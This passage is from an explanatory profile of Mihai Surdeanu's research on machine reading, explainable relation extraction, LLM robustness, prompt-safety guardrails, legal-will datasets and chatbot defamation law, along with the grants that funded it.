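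The team traced seven of 18 errors to complicated grammar. Four others involved names, as when Reach misidentified the chemical BPA as a protein with the same abbreviation. In four more, Reach recorded a tentative statement as a finding. For example, it recorded that CIC promotes a mutant form of p53, from a sentence in which researchers wrote that they investigated whether it does.

### Choosing which papers to read

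In *Learning what to read* (2017), Noriega-Atala, Valenzuela-Escárcega, Morrison and Surdeanu designed a system that chooses which papers to read as it goes. They did this because reading everything is wasteful if a biologist has only one question, and because only about a fifth of the biomedical literature was open access at the time. The Big Mechanism programme paid for part of the work.

The system answers questions about how one protein affects another indirectly. It starts with just the two names. In each round it picks two entities from its growing network, retrieves papers about them, runs Reach on those papers and adds the interactions it finds. It stops when a chain of interactions connects the original pair, when a round adds nothing new, or after ten rounds.

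The main decision is how widely to search. A narrow search returns papers that mention both entities and may report a direct link. A broad search returns papers that mention either one, which takes more reading but brings in new proteins. The team's fixed strategy always started with the narrow search and broadened it only if no papers came back. It sometimes failed because it stayed narrow for too long.

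The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to decide when to broaden the search. The program received +1 for connecting the pair, −1 for failing, and −0.05 for every round, so a quick success scored higher than a slow one. It practised on 500 pairs of entities from a model of pancreatic cancer, and the team tested it on 289 others:

| | Fixed strategy | Learned strategy |
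|---|---|---|
| Searches | 573 | 433 |
| Papers read | 26,197 | 19,883 |
| Pairs connected | 189 | 198 |

The learned strategy read 24% fewer papers and connected nine more pairs. Much of the reduction depended on knowing how many connections each entity already had. Without that information, the program read 27,708 papers, more than the fixed strategy. The test counted any chain between the two entities as a success, so it shows that the search became more efficient but not that the explanations it found were right.

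### From reports to forecasts

DARPA's World Modelers programme applied machine reading to humanitarian crises. According to AIR's *DARPA World Modelers*, the programme aimed to give policymakers models in near real time, because analysing such problems could take months or even years. Surdeanu led one of its projects, Global Reading and Assembly for Semantic, Probabilistic World Models (GRASP). The main result was a chain of three programs. *Eidos, INDRA, & Delphi* (Sharp, Pyarelal and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the chain on a single sentence, which states that "significantly increased conflict" in South Sudan "forced many families to flee" in 2017.

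Eidos first looks for words in the sentence that signal a cause. Here "forced" connects "conflict" to "families". Reach can start from lists of known proteins, but no list covers everything that might affect food supplies. Eidos then follows the grammar outwards to get the full phrases, records that the conflict increased, and attaches the time and place. Finally, it matches each phrase to the closest entry in a list of general concepts, in this case "conflict" and "human migration".

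INDRA, developed at Harvard Medical School, combines claims that several reading programs extract from many documents. It merges duplicates, identifies contradictions and gives each claim a belief score based on how often each program, or each Eidos rule, has been right before. In a simplified example, two sentences support a claim, and each extraction has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the score would be 84%. *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, a later paper on human proteins, found that different programs extracted surprisingly few of the same claims, but that agreement between them was a sign of reliability.

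Delphi turns the claims into a model that can run. It treats the sentence about South Sudan as a clue to how much migration changes when conflict changes:

∂(migration) / ∂(conflict)

The sentence doesn't give a number, so Delphi uses survey data on how large a change people think words such as "significantly" describe. Because their answers vary, Delphi gets a range of possible values. It also links each concept to something measurable, such as the World Bank's net migration figures. In the demonstration, the team made conflict rise at a rate of 0.1*e*⁻ᵗ, quickly at first and then more slowly, and Delphi predicted how migration would change.

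Migration rose in the forecast because the source sentence links it to conflict. The uncertainty band reflected disagreement about what adjectives mean, so it is of little use to a policymaker estimating how many people a real conflict would displace. MITRE examined a larger model with about 20 concepts and found the direction of its forecasts plausible. It also praised being able to trace each claim to its source, but found the starting values hard to explain and noted that the model did not include some of the readers' uncertainty. This assessment was qualitative, and the team was still developing a way to test its models against past events.

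The lab also extended Eidos to Portuguese, since much of the research on subjects such as Brazilian public health isn't available in English. Barbosa, Wong and colleagues (2019) reported in *Enabling Search and Collaborative Assembly of Causal Interactions* that the new reader extracted more than 600,000 causal statements from 120,000 publications with a precision of 62%. That precision figure comes from just 50 statements, so the true value could easily be ten points higher or lower. The team ported only eight rules, and one of them, for sentences in the active voice, produced about 65% of the extractions in a sample of 1,000 articles. Users could search the Portuguese and English claims and combine them in a shared causal map. This system won the 2019 demonstration prize.

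### Grants and other funders

Four DARPA awards have published amounts:

| Project | Amount | Years | Surdeanu's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (Big Mechanism) | $3,630,769 | 2014–2018 | Principal investigator |
| GRASP (World Modelers) | $4,676,602 | 2017–2021 | Principal investigator |
| Program analysis | $265,592 | 2018–2019 | Co-principal investigator |
| Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams | $7.5 million | Not stated | Team member |

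The first three amounts come from Morrison, although Bethard, in *Projects*, lists GRASP as running until 2022. A University of Southern California team received a larger World Modelers award than GRASP, $13 million, according to USC Viterbi's *ISI Researchers to “Model the World” with New DARPA Award* (2018). A team that included Surdeanu and his colleague Kobus Barnard received the $7.5 million to build an agent that understands social cues and helps teams reach their goals. BIO5 doesn't specify Surdeanu's share or duties.

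In 2019, Surdeanu entered the NSF 2026 Idea Machine, a National Science Foundation (NSF) competition that offered prizes rather than research grants. He and the geoscientists Barbara Carrapa and Mihai Ducea proposed artificial intelligence "butlers" that would read the scientific literature alongside researchers. Surdeanu told the Arizona Daily Star that "doing proper science means letting machines help us". The second phase had 33 entries according to the NSF and 32 according to the university. The proposal was not among the seven winners.

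Surdeanu's funders also include the NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Their money is harder to match to particular projects. Morrison's list has no award from any of them that names Surdeanu, but it covers only grants Morrison took part in. Bethard lists several NIH and NSF projects but doesn't name Surdeanu on any of them.

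The Gates Foundation's HBGDki initiative, which concerns children's health and development, helped pay for the work on Eidos, INDRA and Delphi and funded the Portuguese reader. Neither paper gives an amount.

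## How has he responded to large language models, in research and in law?

Surdeanu's preference for explainable models is awkward in a field that now relies on neural networks, especially large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. His group first tried to extract readable rules from neural networks. More recently, it has tested LLMs for weaknesses and used them in its own work, including on legal wills. He and a law professor have also argued that US law should protect the companies behind chatbots from many defamation claims.

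### A network that marks its reasons

*It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (2022), by Tang and Surdeanu, opens with the case for explainable models. In medicine, law and finance, people need decisions they can trust as well as accurate ones. Explanations usually come from a second program that examines a neural network's decision afterwards and generates possible reasons for it. Those reasons may not be the ones the network used. Even if they are, they don't show how to correct a mistake, because changing one part of a network can change everything else it does.

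Zheng Tang and Surdeanu built a neural network that uses its explanations to make its decisions. Given "John's daughter, Emma, likes swimming", one part of the network marks "daughter" as the important word. Another part identifies Emma as John's child, using only the marked word and the two people's names, each replaced with the label "person". Tang and Surdeanu call such explanations faithful by design. That is slightly too strong, because a language model called SpanBERT processes the whole sentence first, so its representation of "daughter" can carry information about the surrounding words.

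Training this network requires sentences with the important words already marked, and these are scarce. The team got some from existing rules. If a rule containing "born in" correctly extracts a birthplace, for example, those words can serve as the explanation. About seven rules per relation covered 21% of the positive training examples in TACRED, one of the two datasets.

For the remaining sentences, the network has to infer the explanation itself. Suppose it is learning from "[person] was born in [city]" and scores "born" at 0.86 and "in" at 0.25. It accepts words above 0.8 and rejects those below 0.2, so "in" is undecided and it tries the explanation with and without that word. The correct relation scores 0.8 with "born" alone and 0.5 with "born in", so the program keeps "born" alone and trains on it. The 2012 Stanford model filled in its hidden sentence labels in a similar way.

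Producing explanations did not make the network less accurate. It had an F1 score of 70.5 on TACRED, compared with 70.1 for SpanBERT alone, and 79.5 on the smaller CoNLL04 dataset, compared with 75.8. Two of the researchers also marked the important words in 100 TACRED sentences that no rule had matched, without seeing any system's answers. The network's choices overlapped with theirs at an F1 of 62, while the best competing explanation method reached 36. That gap is large, although the sample was small and the annotators had worked on the study.

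The last step turns these local explanations into a rule-based system that people can edit. Each marked word becomes the trigger of an Odin rule, and the grammatical links from that word to the two entities supply the rest. Adding the new rules to the hand-written ones gave these F1 scores:

| System | TACRED | CoNLL04 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| With rules from training sentences | 58.2 | 50.8 |
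| With rules from test sentences too | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Neural network | 70.5 | 79.5 |

The third row makes the method look better than it is, because the program wrote some of its rules from the test sentences it then had to label, though it never saw the right answers. The 58.2 is also doubtful, because it implies that the combined rules found 63% of the relations. The two sets found 24% and 30% separately, so together they should have found at most 54.5%. The published table may have two rows swapped, in which case the right figure is 47.4. The CoNLL04 result has neither problem, and there the rules from training sentences raised the score by about 23 points.

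A follow-up, *Bootstrapping Neural Relation and Explanation Classifiers* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2023), uses no labelled training sentences. Hand-written rules label some raw text, the network learns from it and produces new rules, and those rules label more text. Tang and Surdeanu use a small labelled sample to discard any rule that is wrong more than half the time. After four rounds, F1 on TACRED had risen from 37.8 to 54.0. It reached only 48.6 when the network labelled the new text directly instead of producing rules to label it. Tang and Surdeanu suspect that the network overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of its small training set, and that simple grammatical patterns left less room for this.

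### When the neural model won

An earlier experiment had favored less readable methods. *Understanding the Polarity of Events in the Biomedical Literature* (Noriega-Atala, Liang and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of telling whether one protein promotes or inhibits another. The linguistically informed method, an improved version of a step in Reach, counts negative words along the grammatical path between the two names. An odd number means inhibition and an even number means promotion. "Inactivated Bad is sufficient to antagonize p38 MAPK" contains two, "inactivated" and "antagonize", so the method correctly classifies the protein Bad as promoting p38 MAPK.

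The best neural network beat it by 0.968 to 0.862 in F1. But the team also ran the network with the protein names hidden, and the results then look rather different:

| Test sentences | Counting method | Best neural network | Network with names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.862 | 0.968 | 0.874 |
| Easy sample (62) | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.942 |
| Hard sample (67) | 0.143 | 0.757 | 0.576 |

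The labels in the full dataset came from a database that listed a single effect for each pair of proteins. The same pair could appear in both training and test sentences, so a network could score well by memorizing the pair's effect and ignoring the grammar. When the protein names were hidden, the network lost almost all of its lead.

The hard sample, by contrast, is unfair to the counting method. It consists of sentences on which Reach's original version of the method had disagreed with the database, so the new version was bound to do badly. Still, the network did much better than the counting method on sentences with several negative words, even with the names hidden. The counting method was much faster, and the team suggested keeping it for simple sentences and using the network for complicated ones.

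### Rules that match by meaning

The lab's rules still handled unexpected wording poorly. A rule that requires a person as the subject of "founded" and an organisation as its object will match "Bill Gates founded Microsoft" but not "Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft". In *Best of Both Worlds*, Vacareanu, Alam and colleagues (2024) kept such rules and added a neural network to catch sentences that almost match.

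The system first tries to match each rule exactly. If none fits, the network converts the rules and the sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), measures how similar they are, and counts a similarity above a set threshold as a match. The network learned from about 5.6 million pairs of rules and sentences, which a program generated without human labeling. The program took two entities in a sentence and wrote a rule for the grammatical path between them. ChatGPT paraphrased some of the sentences to teach the network that different wordings can express the same relation.

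The team tested it on relations with only one or five example sentences each. On TACRED with one example, exact matching alone had an F1 of 5.6 because it found just 3% of the relations. The combined system scored 24.5, about twice the score of the best earlier neural model. It also came first on TACRED with five examples and in one of two tests on another dataset, but in the other test the older model beat it by 29.0 to 16.8.

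The more distinctive experiment concerned repairs. Two experts each had up to two hours to improve the rules for one relation, which links a company to its parent organisation. They could replace an oddly specific rule, derived from a sentence about a brand name, with a general one such as "subsidiary of". The F1 scores for that relation were:

| Rules | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
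| Before editing | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Edited by expert 1 | 19.4 | 31.8 |
| Edited by expert 2 | 19.8 | 34.0 |

Vacareanu and colleagues report a gain of up to 26% at the original threshold, and the stricter threshold roughly doubled the score. Nobody retrained the network, and performance on the other relations didn't drop. Surdeanu wants explainable models to let a person who sees a mistake fix it without breaking something else. The scores are still low, though, and the explanation is only partial, because a user can see which rule matched a sentence but not why the network judged the two to be similar.

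### Studying LLMs directly

A 2025 method by Mahdi Rahimi, Razvan-Gabriel Dumitru and Surdeanu extracts relations with no hand-written rules or training examples. An LLM first summarises the text with a focus on the relation, narrows the list of possible relations and generates examples. A second prompt combines these into the final question. On four datasets, the method far outperformed earlier systems that also used no training examples. It removes the need for distant supervision, which Surdeanu had worked on at Stanford, but it also lacks the editable rules he had defended for a decade.

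In other studies, Surdeanu has looked for weaknesses in the models. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Minglai Yang, Surdeanu and four colleagues describe GSM-DC, a set of school-level maths problems they built. A program represents each problem as a graph showing which quantities depend on which, then adds a chosen number of irrelevant facts. A question about pencils might also mention how many chairs are in the next room. Because the graph contains the correct solution path, the program can check every step of a model's solution as well as the final answer.

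The distractions led models to use the wrong quantities and also to make more mistakes in arithmetic. The error rate roughly followed a power law:

error ≈ *c* × *m*ᵟ

Here *m* is the number of irrelevant facts, *c* is a constant, and the exponent δ was larger for problems that needed more steps. Hypothetically, quadrupling the number of irrelevant facts would double the errors if δ were 0.5 and quadruple them if it were 1. Training on heavily distracting problems made models more robust. A search that scored partial solutions as it went also helped, improving the accuracy of individual steps by up to 6.29% on problems unlike those in training. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so irrelevant facts may affect current models less.

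Reza Sanayei, Srdjan Vesic, Eduardo Blanco and Surdeanu found a related weakness the same year, when they asked LLMs to rank the arguments in a debate. They compared these rankings with those of a formal theory that scores each argument based on which other arguments support or attack it. The LLMs were given only the dialogue, and their rankings matched the theory's moderately well. The match was weaker when the debates were longer or the discussion didn't flow naturally.

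Surdeanu returned to his older interest in explanations in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), written with Islam. The paper presents a guardrail, a program that checks the prompts people send to an LLM and flags unsafe ones. As in his work with Tang, one classifier is trained to make the decision and another to mark the words that explain it. An LLM produced the example explanations for training. LLMs are prone to confirmation bias, finding support for a conclusion they already have, so the two researchers designed the process to counteract it. On three datasets, their guardrail matched or outperformed the best existing ones, although it is considerably smaller.

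The small model's explanations were its weaker part. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its ability to mark the right words was limited. The paper introduces a later guardrail, ARBITER, which works out a safe and an unsafe interpretation of each prompt before choosing between them. A third guardrail, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), also learned from the explanations that Islam and Surdeanu had collected.

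### Legal wills

Surdeanu, who had worked on patent cases at Lex Machina, returned to law with Derek Bambauer, then a law professor at the University of Arizona and now at the University of Florida. In 2022 they and their colleagues, led by Alice Kwak, released a dataset for testing whether a program can judge if a statement in a will is valid. Each example combines the statement, the relevant law and the circumstances when the person who made the will died, because all three matter. For instance, whether a gift to a sister takes effect may depend on whether she is still alive and what the law provides if she isn't.

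A model trained on wills from Tennessee had an F1 score of 96.41 on other Tennessee wills, but only 66.32 on wills from another state. Each US state has its own laws on wills, so developers would probably have to adapt such a tool for each state.

That model received the relevant law along with the statement, but in practice someone has to find the law first. In 2025 Islam, Kwak, Bambauer, Clayton Morrison and Surdeanu built a system that searches a state's statutes both for shared words and for similar meaning, then uses an LLM to pick out the provisions that apply. All six LLMs the team tested on statements from Tennessee and Idaho did better with the search than without it. GPT-5-mini gained the most, with accuracy rising 41 percentage points for Tennessee and 49 for Idaho.

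### "Authorbots"

Surdeanu's main public statement on AI is *Authorbots* (Bambauer and Surdeanu, 2023), an essay for a symposium in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. *Authorbots* describes ChatGPT as "an auto-completion tool on steroids". ChatGPT predicts likely words from patterns in its training data, whether or not they are true, and a leading question can easily cause it to make mistakes. Bambauer and Surdeanu also wrote that it could not reason. That judgement now looks wrong, and Surdeanu's own wills system relies on LLM reasoning.

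The essay asks who is liable when a chatbot defames someone, that is, damages a person's reputation with a false statement. Section 230, a US statute, protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provided, but not for content they helped create. Bambauer and Surdeanu therefore distinguish cases by where the false claim came from:

| Source of the claim | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
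|---|---|
| The chatbot made it up | Probably not, though negligence would be hard to prove |
| Training data, reworded | Probably |
| Training data, nearly word for word | Probably |
| A user's leading question | Unclear; the user may be liable |

They recommend that Section 230 cover ChatGPT, particularly early in its development, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't hold the technology back. They thought the harm would be small because few people took ChatGPT's answers seriously. Surdeanu also discussed the argument on a Lawfare podcast, *Large Language Negligence* (Patja, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2023).

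Eugene Volokh, a law professor who wrote for the same symposium, disagreed in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. He argued that a person who assembles a libel from other people's words is responsible for it, and so is a company whose program does the same. He added that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Volokh accepted that accurate restatements might be protected, so the two sides disagree mainly about how far the statute's protection should extend.

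The legal question still appears unsettled. An opinion piece in the Daily Journal argues that Section 230 doesn't cover chatbots, and cites a lawsuit against Google by a company called Wolf River, which alleges that Google's AI Overview made damaging claims about it that appeared nowhere else on the internet. If so, Section 230 probably wouldn't protect Google even on Bambauer and Surdeanu's reading.
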